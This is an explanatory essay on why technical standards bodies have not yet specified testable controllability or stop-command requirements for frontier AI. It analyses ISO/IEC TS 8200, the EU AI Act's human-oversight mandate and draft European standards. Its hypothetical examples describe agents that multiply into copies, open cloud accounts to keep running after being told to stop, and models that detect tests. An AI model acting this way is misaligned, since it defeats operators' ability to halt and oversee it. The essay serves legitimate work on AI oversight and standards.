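# Why technical standards bodies have not yet specified controllability requirements for frontier AI

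## What a technical standard is and what a controllability requirement would contain

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, describing or managing something, so that people who have never met can rely on the same result. There are standards for the dimensions of shipping containers, testing fire doors and running medical laboratories. Most are voluntary, though a law or a contract can make one binding. Standards bodies publish them, but committees of experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society usually write the drafts.

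Three bodies matter most for AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its members are national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint committee that two European standards organisations set up in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency that develops measurement methods and publishes guidance. All three have worked on AI risk, and SC 42 has produced a document with "controllability" in its title, but none has yet published a testable requirement for keeping frontier AI under human control.

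Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Many of those systems are agents, in which a model works through a task over many steps, with little human input, by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It can range in severity from an agent that keeps launching jobs on rented servers after its operator has cancelled the task to a model that copies itself to machines its developer cannot reach. Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a human or other outside agent intervene in how it functions.

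### Consensus and the kinds of document

ISO and IEC committees work by consensus, in a weaker sense than the word has in ordinary speech. In the rules for their technical work, ISO/IEC (2026) define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take all parties' views into account. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, has the same definition, and Mark Nottingham, who writes about internet standards, quotes similar ones from EU law and US federal policy.

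The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. An important part of the concerned interests, not just one delegate, has to maintain the objection on the record at meetings. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed if that fails, because sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". When a draft goes to the national bodies for a formal vote, it passes as an International Standard if two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A large enough minority can therefore block a standard, and a contested number in the draft, such as a maximum time or a minimum success rate, gives opponents something specific to vote against.

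The type of document a committee publishes depends on how much agreement it can reach and what the text is for. An International Standard has passed through the whole procedure. A committee can publish a technical specification when the subject is still under development or when it cannot settle every technical issue in time. A technical specification may contain requirements, and the ISO/IEC rules allow two committees to publish competing ones, provided neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. ISO describes technical specifications as documents for immediate use and feedback, with the intention that they may later become International Standards. A technical report provides only information, such as a summary of a survey or an explanation of current practice, and the rules bar it from containing requirements or recommendations.

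Many sentences in a standard are not binding. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a standard used only "should" in its provisions on shutting down AI systems, an auditor would have no shutdown requirement to enforce.

European harmonised standards have a legal effect that the other types lack. The European Commission first sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal mandate to write standards in support of a particular EU law. The committee drafts the standard, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission reviews it against the law. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that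 authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. This helps providers a great deal, because without such a standard they have to devise their own proof of compliance and defend it point by point.

Bisconti and Galisai stress that the presumption comes from the citation, not from the quality of the text. It also covers only what the Commission requested. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The resulting work concerns "high-risk AI systems", the Act's category for uses such as hiring or medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models can instead use the voluntary Code of Practice to help show compliance, but it does not carry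 the presumption.

NIST's guidance is outside this system. The agency consults widely but writes the text itself, without a vote of national members, and compliance is voluntary. US federal law gives companies that follow the guidance no equivalent of the European presumption, though regulators, customers and courts may still use it as a guide to reasonable practice.

### Performance and process

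A standard can set requirements for a product or for the organisation that makes it. A performance requirement obliges the maker to show that the product has a given property to a specified degree under a specified test. A process requirement obliges the organisation to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the results.

Car brakes illustrate the first kind. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, a binding rule in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires that a car travelling at 100 km/h be able to stop within 70 metres. Suppose the factory that makes the brakes also follows a quality procedure that requires it to inspect incoming parts, log defects, train new staff and review customer complaints every year. An auditor can confirm all of that from records without testing a car. A factory could therefore pass the audit while making mediocre brakes, or fail it for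 lack of paperwork while making excellent ones.

Process requirements are still useful. A complaints review, for example, can catch a fault that nobody thought to test for, and it continues after the sale. Performance requirements have the advantage of surviving changes in technology. The brake standard also contains a design requirement, that a foot control must operate the brakes, which is poorly suited to driverless cars. In June 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed dropping this requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the required stopping distances would not change.

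Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can require processes and evidence but cannot set pass thresholds that suit every use. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that a general standard define the families of tests and that each sector's own document set the thresholds. Frontier AI fits this scheme badly because the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a software firm at the same time, and the concern about losing control of it is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unclear which sector's committee would set the thresholds.

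### The five parts of a testable requirement

The brake rule contains five things that any testable requirement needs: a property, a metric, a test method, test conditions and a pass threshold. A comparable requirement for a frontier AI agent might read: *on an authorised stop command, the agent shall halt within t seconds, in at least a share p of trials, under conditions C, as measured by method M.* No standards body has adopted this hypothetical requirement, and the letters stand for details that someone would have to find out or decide.

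| Part | Car brake | Stop command for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car can stop quickly | The agent halts when an authorised person orders it to |
| Metric | Metres from first force on the brake control to a full stop | Seconds from command to halt, and the share of trials within t |
| Test method | Six stops from 100 km/h, each as short as the driver can manage | Method M: a set number of trials in a specified test environment |
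| Conditions | Specified vehicle loads, dry road of known grip, 0 to 40 °C, wind of at most 5 m/s | Conditions C: tasks, tools, permissions, length of run |
| Pass threshold | 70 m or less in at least one of the six stops | Within t seconds in at least a share p of trials |

The five parts need not all be in one document. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting texts that assessors can check products against, treats requirements, test methods and the rules for assessment as separate categories of provision. The brake rule, for example, relies on a method and a reference tyre from ASTM, a private standards organisation, to establish how much grip the test road has. Without them, the 70-metre requirement would be harder to meet on some tracks than on others.

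A controllability requirement would have to define what it means for an agent to stop. A car has stopped when its wheels and body are at rest, but an agent has no such obvious resting state. It may have started other programs, delegated work to other agents, scheduled a job for later or placed an order that a supplier is already packing. A drafter has to say which of these must cease for the agent to count as halted, and whether an abrupt halt is desirable in the middle of a task such as moving a company's database. The drafter also has to choose what to test. An operator can kill the process on which the agent runs, which tests the machinery around the model, or tell the model to stop, which tests the model's behaviour. An agent that ignores every instruction could still pass the first test if the operator can reliably shut down its server. That test may be adequate until the agent has a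 password to a server the operator doesn't control, because the agent could then keep running there.

"Authorised" needs a definition too. If anyone can issue the command, an attacker can use it to disable the agent; if the checks are too strict, the right person may be locked out in an emergency. NHTSA left a similar question open in its brake proposal. Sidley reports that it took "no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct a driverless car to stop, or on how the car should respond. According to NHTSA's own summary, the change ensures that such vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", and requirements for driving in real-world scenarios will follow separately. NHTSA could defer the question of command because stopping distance is meaningful without it, but a controllability requirement for an AI agent has to address how the agent responds to the command.

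**Metric.** Under the brake rule, measurement starts when force is applied to the control and ends when the vehicle comes to a full stop. For the agent, timing could start when the operator presses a button, when the message arrives or when the model first processes it. These moments could be far apart if the agent is waiting on a slow tool. Timing could end at the agent's last action or at the last effect of that action on the outside world. Once the drafters choose the start and end points, they can write the requirement as P(T ≤ t | C) ≥ p, where T is the time from command to halt. This means that under conditions C, the agent must have a probability of at least p of halting within t seconds. It is less clear whether anyone can measure that probability reliably for a frontier model.

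**Test method.** A car passes the brake test if just one of its six stops is short enough, so the test shows only what the brakes are capable of. A stop command that worked one time in six would be worthless, so the agent's test has to establish reliability, which takes many more trials. If p is 0.99 and the trials are independent, the agent has to halt in time in 299 consecutive trials before a tester can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 99 per cent. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to 473. For p = 0.999, the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. These figures also assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use.

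Different laboratories must also get similar answers. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same AI model can give different outputs from identical inputs, so a standard cannot require identical results. They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of the measured property when testers vary the set-up in controlled ways. Two laboratories testing the stop command could see quite different runs and still agree, if both found that the model stopped in time in nearly the same share of runs.

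A controllability requirement would have to list the conditions under which an AI agent must be able to stop. Brake engineers know how stopping depends on load, grip, slope, temperature and speed well enough to use a formula. For a car too slow to reach the test speed, the limit on stopping distance in metres is 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in km/h, which gives 70 metres at 100 km/h. Where the rule gives a range of conditions, the car must pass at every point in it. The list for an agent would have to come from knowledge of what makes agents fail to stop. Plausible candidates include how long the agent has been running, how close it is to finishing, how many other agents it directs, and whether it has read a web page containing instructions to carry on. Nobody has a formula that links any of these to stopping time. If the list omits a condition that matters, agents could be certified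 because they stop in the laboratory and still fail to stop in use.

The last part, the **pass threshold**, depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk people will accept. An agent that takes one action a minute can do little harm in five seconds, but one that issues a thousand commands a second can do a lot. Choosing t therefore requires an estimate of harm per second. Choosing p requires a judgment about how often a failure to stop is tolerable, which testing alone cannot provide. A committee could agree on every other part and still disagree about these two numbers. The remaining questions are which of the five parts the documents from SC 42, JTC 21, NIST and the drafters of the EU's Code already contain, and why the rest are missing.

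## Controllability as ISO/IEC defines it

The SC 42 document with "controllability" in its title is ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a 34-page technical specification usually called TS 8200. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and its introduction describes it as primarily guidance on design and use. The project began about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. SC 42 agreed to put it to a ballot in the spring of 2021, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

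TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989:2022, SC 42's vocabulary of AI terms. Under that definition, a system is controllable if a controller can intervene in how it works. TS 8200 specifies that the controller is an authorised human or another external agent. The definition does not distinguish degrees of controllability, so a system that halts within a second of a command and one that takes an hour both count as controllable.

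The controller need not be a person. ISO/IEC state that TS 8200 "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". One AI system that can halt another therefore satisfies the definition, even if no human could halt either of them in time. The Code of Practice describes loss of control as humans losing control. A company could therefore meet the ISO/IEC definition by putting a second model in charge of the first and still have the problem the Code describes.

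The definition also places control outside the AI. ISO/IEC infer from it that an AI system does not control itself, and they treat a controllable system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the means of control. An off switch fits this description well, as does a monitor that can cut an agent's network access. A model that stops because training has made it inclined to obey fits less well, since whether the command works then depends on the AI system it is meant to control.

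According to TS 8200, a system can be controllable if it can show its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and if it can accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another.

### States, transitions and handovers

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation, such as training a model or saving it to disk. The numbers inside a neural network vary continuously, so designers have to divide that range into separate states. ISO/IEC recommend that each state mean something for the system's purpose, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified people through logs or debugging tools, and be reachable through defined operations. Designers can then sort the states into safe and unsafe, and separately into working and failing. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system is in a failing but safe state when it wrongly blocks a loan because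 it mispredicted the applicant's ability to repay.

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". TS 8200 defines 31 terms of its own, but loss of control is not among them. The closest is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". ISO/IEC's list of reasons for this state, which it says is incomplete, includes broken communications, defects, limited resources and security problems. Read literally, the definition covers only inability, so it leaves out an agent that receives a command and could follow it but disobeys, which is much of the worry about frontier models. Such an agent would presumably be in some other kind of unsafe state.

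A transition between states can begin with a controller's instruction, a rule in the system itself or an outside event. Designers should decide in advance which target states are acceptable, and testers should check that the system reaches them. Once a transition starts, the system calls functions and allocates resources. It may then need time to adapt, because its own action has changed its surroundings. A car that has just sped up, for instance, meets more air resistance and has to adjust its stability control. If the transition fails, the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This is a sensible fallback for many machines, but after a failed stop command it returns the system to the running state that the operator wanted to end.

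ISO/IEC treats transferring control separately from using it. A control point is a place on the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function, and the control points that serve a particular purpose make up a span of control. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes it over, perhaps with a confirmation. This can happen before anyone issues a command. A transfer takes time, energy and other resources, and TS 8200 has clauses on estimating them. It also involves uncertainty, because the operator may not know what the system was about to do and the system may be unable to detect whether the operator is ready.

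The introduction to TS 8200 says that a transfer of control "ideally" happens within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and that the effectiveness of control "can be tested". ISO/IEC's original proposal for the project used stronger wording, saying that the transfer "should be easily executable" within such limits and that its effectiveness "needs to be tested". An editor may have weakened the wording simply to follow the house rules, which keep requirements out of introductions. Neither version gives numerical limits for what counts as "reasonable".

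The last clause of TS 8200, about four pages long, covers verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The clause includes functional and non-functional tests. In software, functional tests usually check whether a feature works, and non-functional tests usually check how well it works, for example how fast. The clause also covers retrospective validation, and two annexes offer sample documentation for the results.

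ISO/IEC are less definite about what counts as a good result. They consider control effective if its side effects are acceptable, the controller acts through the correct span of control and "control works as intended". An engineer cannot determine from these criteria whether 98 successful stops out of 100 is good enough.

TS 8200 supplies the first of the five parts of a testable requirement, the property, along with a useful vocabulary for describing it. It partly supplies a metric, because the cost of control includes time, which a drafter could express as seconds from command to halt. It also outlines a test method, but the outline covers every kind of AI system in four pages, which is too little detail for two laboratories to follow the same procedure for a coding agent. The user has to supply the test conditions and the pass threshold.

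TS 8200 has a clause headed "requirements" and a short one on levels of controllability, and a buyer could write one of those levels into a contract. But someone would still have to decide which level a given agent needs, and that is hard to do in a document that also has to serve credit scoring and vehicles. One would expect TS 8200 to leave that choice open under Bisconti and Galisai's division of labour, in which general standards set out the tests and sector documents set the thresholds.

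### A forklift and forty agents

The framework works well for a machine that hands over control to an operator. An automated forklift, for example, might halt in front of a fallen pallet and alert an operator. It has only a few states, such as travelling, lifting, waiting, under manual control, and stopped with the load lowered, and a coloured light can show the current one. Its control points are the emergency stop, the steering and the lift lever. The operator takes control by climbing on and pressing a button, which takes perhaps half a minute and causes some delay to the trucks behind. The operator may not know what the forklift's cameras have missed, but a designer can reduce that risk by adding a display and requiring a confirmation before the forklift moves.

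A tester can repeat this handover 300 times with different loads and expect the forklift to behave the same way on an ordinary shift. Machines can be built to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution during them, but its engineers had to put that behaviour in.

A committee for a single sector can define controllability around a specific case. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", and rates how hard a hazardous event would be to control in four classes, from C0 to C3. These classes presuppose an attentive driver, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, so they cannot apply directly to highly automated cars that do not rely on one. The paper proposes to replace the driver's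 reactions with the car's ability to fall back to safety, and to consider how well people outside the car can anticipate its behaviour.

Some language-model agents fit the framework better than others. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, worked in a single window. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) reports that the user could take control by hovering over the agent's virtual browser. TS 8200 describes this arrangement well, because the browser was the control point and showed much of what the user needed to know.

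Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new supplier, and the agent starts 40 copies of itself. Some rent servers, some email the old supplier, and some place orders through outside services. Halfway through, the company's operator wants to stop all of it.

The group has too many states to list. If each of the 40 copies has just five possible states, the group has 5⁴⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A sensible engineer would instead track a summary, such as the number of copies still running, which has only 41 possible values. But that number does not show what the copies have already started, and it is correct only if the operator knows about every copy. A copy on a rented server may be writing its logs where the operator cannot read them.

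ISO/IEC acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that "unidentified states can always exist" because nobody can fully determine a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance. They also class uncertain states as unsafe. If an unidentified state counts as uncertain, any system built on deep learning may have unsafe states missing from its list.

The warehouse operator could take over by driving the forklift, but no one person can take over the work of 40 agents. Just finding out what they were all doing would take 80 minutes, at two minutes per copy. In practice the only useful intervention is to halt them, and many of the control points for that belong to cloud companies, email providers and suppliers.

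It is also unclear where the system ends. TS 8200 uses a definition from systems engineering in which a complete system includes all the equipment, software, services and staff necessary for its self-sufficient use. If this includes the outside services an agent uses, the operator lacks authority over much of the system. If it excludes them, the system can count as stopped while a job the agent scheduled keeps running on someone else's machine.

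TS 8200 has a clause on collaborative control, so its framework is not limited to a single controller. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives a fuller picture by applying a hazard analysis method to AI. Its diagrams show layers of control. In the bottom layer, people directly control a process that includes an AI, and managers, executives and regulators sit above them. Other systems that include AI interact with this one from the side. One diagram also covers actors or agents that subvert control, whereas the forklift example has no agent that works against its own controller.

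Side effects also matter more for the 40 agents. ISO/IEC note that some side effects are irreversible and advise particular care in fields such as manufacturing. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that is guaranteed either to happen or not to happen. The company could move each customer record this way, so that a sudden halt never left half a record behind, but it could not do the same with an email that a supplier has already read and acted on.

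Testing also relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is safe enough for the forklift, but some frontier models can recognise that they are being tested. For those models, even a perfect run of several hundred stops would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

TS 8200 could still be of some use to someone drafting a stop requirement for agents. Its term "span of control" is a good name for the set of accounts, servers and permissions that an operator must be able to shut off. Drafters could require a developer to list these before an agent starts work, which would be a process requirement and fairly easy to meet.

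### Management systems and risk management

Two of SC 42's other documents, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, deal with the organisation around the AI. "Control" has a different meaning here. ISO/IEC TS 8200 explains that in 23894 it refers to an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A company rule against giving agents a credit card would be a control in this sense, whether or not the agents halt on command.

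ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO's general risk management approach to AI. As guidance, it advises organisations to identify, assess and treat their AI risks and keep them under review, but does not require them to.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, does contain requirements, and organisations can be certified to it. The European standards bodies adopted it in March 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It requires "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess its AI risks, decide what to do about them, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. These are process requirements, like the quality procedure in the brake factory.

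ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor could therefore certify a developer that has found its agent ignores one stop command in 50, recorded the risk, assigned someone to manage it and accepted it for now. A developer whose agent has stopped every time could get the same certificate. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so the first developer could replace its model with a worse one and still hold the certificate until the next audit.

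A certificate is still useful to a customer, because a company that has one probably has someone assigned to read reports of an agent failing to stop, and a procedure for acting on them. But a customer who wants to know how often the agent fails to stop would need test results.

### Current projects

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) reports 44 active projects as of September 2024, 23 of them new since the previous plan. The new areas include human oversight, system logging, human-machine teaming and uncertainty quantification.

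The human oversight project is ISO/IEC 42105. SC 42 agreed to ballot it in April 2023, and it was still a committee draft two years later, when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) named it among the documents that would guide compliance testing. By November 2025 it had become a draft International Standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), and the German standards body DIN took public comments on it until 16 February 2026. The document is guidance, so even as a full International Standard it would advise organisations on oversight without setting a test that an agent has to pass.

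Firm requirements are more likely to come from the work on functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its protective equipment working correctly. In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to ballot a project titled "Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements", and by September 2024 it was developing a three-part series, ISO/IEC 22440, with an IEC subcommittee. An earlier technical report in the same field covered using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The forklift's emergency stop is an example, provided the AI cannot override it. The equivalent for a frontier agent would be a barrier between the agent and the outside services it uses, which the operator could close whatever the agent did. This would help with the 40 copies if all of them had to go through the barrier.

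SC 42 has also begun to address generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The 2024 plan mentions amending existing standards to cover it, and one working group's list of ideas included criteria and a methodology for evaluating trustworthy AI systems. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. SC 42 was due to discuss it at its meeting in Singapore that month. A shared test method would fill one of the gaps in TS 8200 only if the tests included stopping an agent, and most benchmarks measure how well a model performs tasks.

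Other committees have begun work that explicitly mentions agents. In December 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, prepared a notice to SC 42 about new work on a trust framework for agentic AI, *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025). A list of new proposals from ISO (2026) includes an August submission from its blockchain committee on governing "agent trustworthiness", although the title does not make clear what kind of agent. Trust and governance are broad subjects, and neither title mentions a test of whether an agent stops.

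Insurers have a more direct interest in such tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for "prescriptive AI agent standards" similar to those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, whose contributors include people from insurance companies and AI developers, want insurers to use scores from performance evaluations when setting prices. Those scores would have to be comparable across developers.

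## Human oversight and the mandate of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

SC 42's national members vote on which projects it takes up, whereas much of JTC 21's work is drafting standards that the European Commission lists in a standardisation request. European committees may also write standards without a request, but complying with those standards brings no presumption of conformity. The Commission also gives the standards bodies grants, usually for specific tasks such as developing a particular harmonised standard. The request does not cover frontier AI models, so JTC 21's experts have less reason to spend time on them.

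### The standardisation request

The Commission sent its first standardisation request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It issued a second, M/613, in June 2025, almost eleven months after the Act entered into force. M/613 legally replaces M/593, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals the earlier request and sets out the whole mandate again. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) nevertheless refers to M/613 as an amendment.

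The new request covers "high-risk AI systems", as its title states, and does not mention general-purpose models. The Commission revised the requirements to match the final text of the Act but deliberately kept the scope and list of standards from 2023. That list predates the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission could have added standards for these models when it rewrote the request in June 2025, but it did not.

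The request covers ten areas, each tied to an article of the Act. Most of the document numbers in the table come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an October draft with an annex on how JTC 21's standards relate to each other. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Area in the request | Article of the AI Act | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
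| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency towards users | 13 | prEN 18229 series |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15(4) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate assessment framework |

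The request allows JTC 21 to write performance requirements. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", and the standards must include, where applicable, test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. But the request also allows specifications based on processes or methods, so a committee that cannot agree on a numerical threshold can still meet the request that way.

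The Commission asked for much more measurement of accuracy than of human oversight. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable accuracy metrics and, where justified, must supply metrics for certain kinds of system. The two-sentence part on human oversight requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14" but does not mention metrics. The general part of the request refers to that part for requirements on sector-specific oversight, but the human oversight part contains none. This omission is unfortunate if Bisconti and Galisai are right that thresholds belong in sector documents.

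If the drafters cannot consider every purpose an AI system might have, the request requires them to offer at least "a range of technical solutions and options" from which the manufacturer can choose to suit its own system. This is sensible for a standard that has to cover both border control and exam marking, but it also favours a choice of measures over a single test that every product must pass.

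### Overseeing a system and controlling a model

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

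EU law already requires that people be able to stop some AI systems, but it sets no time limit or success rate. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider has to work out what counts as proportionate.

The requirement depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need a third-party assessment, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system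 whose intended purpose matches none of the Annex III use cases cannot be high-risk under that annex.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a recruiter notices that everyone who has taken a career break is at the bottom. The recruiter can ignore the ranking, read the applications and switch the system off until the supplier has found the fault. The system's purpose determines nearly everything about this kind of oversight. The main harm is unfair rejection, the obvious supervisor is someone who knows about hiring, and the recruiter has days to act because the bank has not yet written to any applicants. A designer can plan for this oversight before the product goes on sale.

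Now suppose that three months after releasing a general-purpose model, its developer discovers that the model sometimes opens accounts with cloud companies when working as an agent on long tasks, so that it can carry on after a customer has told it to stop. The developer has to find the copies that are doing this, cut off their access and retrain the model. Thousands of customers are using it for purposes the developer never listed. No recruiter or other supervisor sees everything these copies do, and disregarding the model's output does not shut down a server it has already started.

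Both cases could involve the same model. If the bank's ranking system runs on it, the recruiter's stop button ends the bank's ranking but does not affect other copies of the model. The bank could comply fully with Article 14 while the developer was losing control of the model in the Code of Practice's sense.

The two kinds of control overlap somewhat. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the 40 agents in the earlier example had been screening job applicants, their provider would have had to design oversight for the whole group. But they were moving customer records, which is not on the list of high-risk uses. Neither is writing software, although coding agents are among the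 systems whose loss of control would worry a frontier developer most.

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot built on one of these models, can be classified as high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that a provider whose system has many intended uses should describe all of them, so that it is possible to assess whether any would make the system high-risk. But the classification applies to a system and its uses. The underlying model has no intended purpose in this sense, so a drafter cannot usefully begin by asking what it is for.

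### The draft standards on oversight and risk

JTC 21 first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. By March 2026 it had moved transparency and human oversight to a new Part 3, whose title appears in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project notice from the Serbian standards body. By the summer, Part 3 covered only human oversight. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in any sector.

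DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and says it took comments until 7 October. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, explains that such a public enquiry is open to all stakeholders in a CEN-CENELEC member country, including people who do not belong to a standards body. Outsiders see less of the process before that stage. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026.

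The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 14 closely. One group of clauses sets functional requirements for the means a designated person uses to intervene, with separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state. Another group sorts oversight measures into three categories: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. This looks like the range of options the Commission asked for. A provider of the applicant-ranking system might choose to have decisions reviewed afterwards, because the bank can correct a wrong ranking before it sends any letters. A provider of power-grid software would probably need continuous monitoring.

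One of the two headings that bear directly on the stop command is "Reaction timeframe". A testable requirement needs a quantity of this sort, and ISO/IEC's TS 8200 sets no limit for it. In the draft, however, the clause takes up less than a page and sits in a group on integrating oversight with risk management. This suggests that JTC 21 has not fixed a number of seconds and that the provider derives the timeframe from its own analysis of what could go wrong and how quickly. That would be the reasonable choice for a standard that covers every sector.

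The other heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". JTC 21 evidently accepts that some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. An agent that issues a thousand commands a second would also be too fast. It is unclear from the heading what a provider must do in that case. The requirement could be an automatic cut-off or merely documentation of the problem, which would be much weaker.

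The only heading in the table of contents with the word "testing" concerns automation bias, a supervisor's tendency to trust a system too much. Testing for this is worthwhile, since a stop button is useless if the supervisor never sees a reason to press it. But the table of contents lists no test clause for the stop function itself, so any test of it would have to come from the functional requirements or from the companion standard on risk management.

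That companion is prEN 18228, which JTC 21 sent out for comment in 2026. In Germany the enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes a process in which the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, applies controls and monitors whether they work. It has clauses on test plans and testing in real-world conditions. According to its scope clause, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

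This arrangement is stricter than it may sound. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide how much risk it will accept, and much of that risk may be to the organisation itself. The European draft expressly excludes risks to organisations and deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider might decide that an operator must be able to halt its product within ten seconds in 99 per cent of trials. An assessor could then check test results against the provider's own metric and threshold. However, the assessor could not compare two providers, because a competitor might have chosen one minute and 95 per cent.

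The draft would also be awkward to apply to a frontier model. The provider has to set its risk criteria in the context of the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside that purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An agent might open new accounts after a stop command without anyone having misused it. A careful provider could still record this behaviour as a hazard, since the draft includes a step for identifying risk-related characteristics of the AI system. But the provider would have to estimate the probability of harm across uses it has not described.

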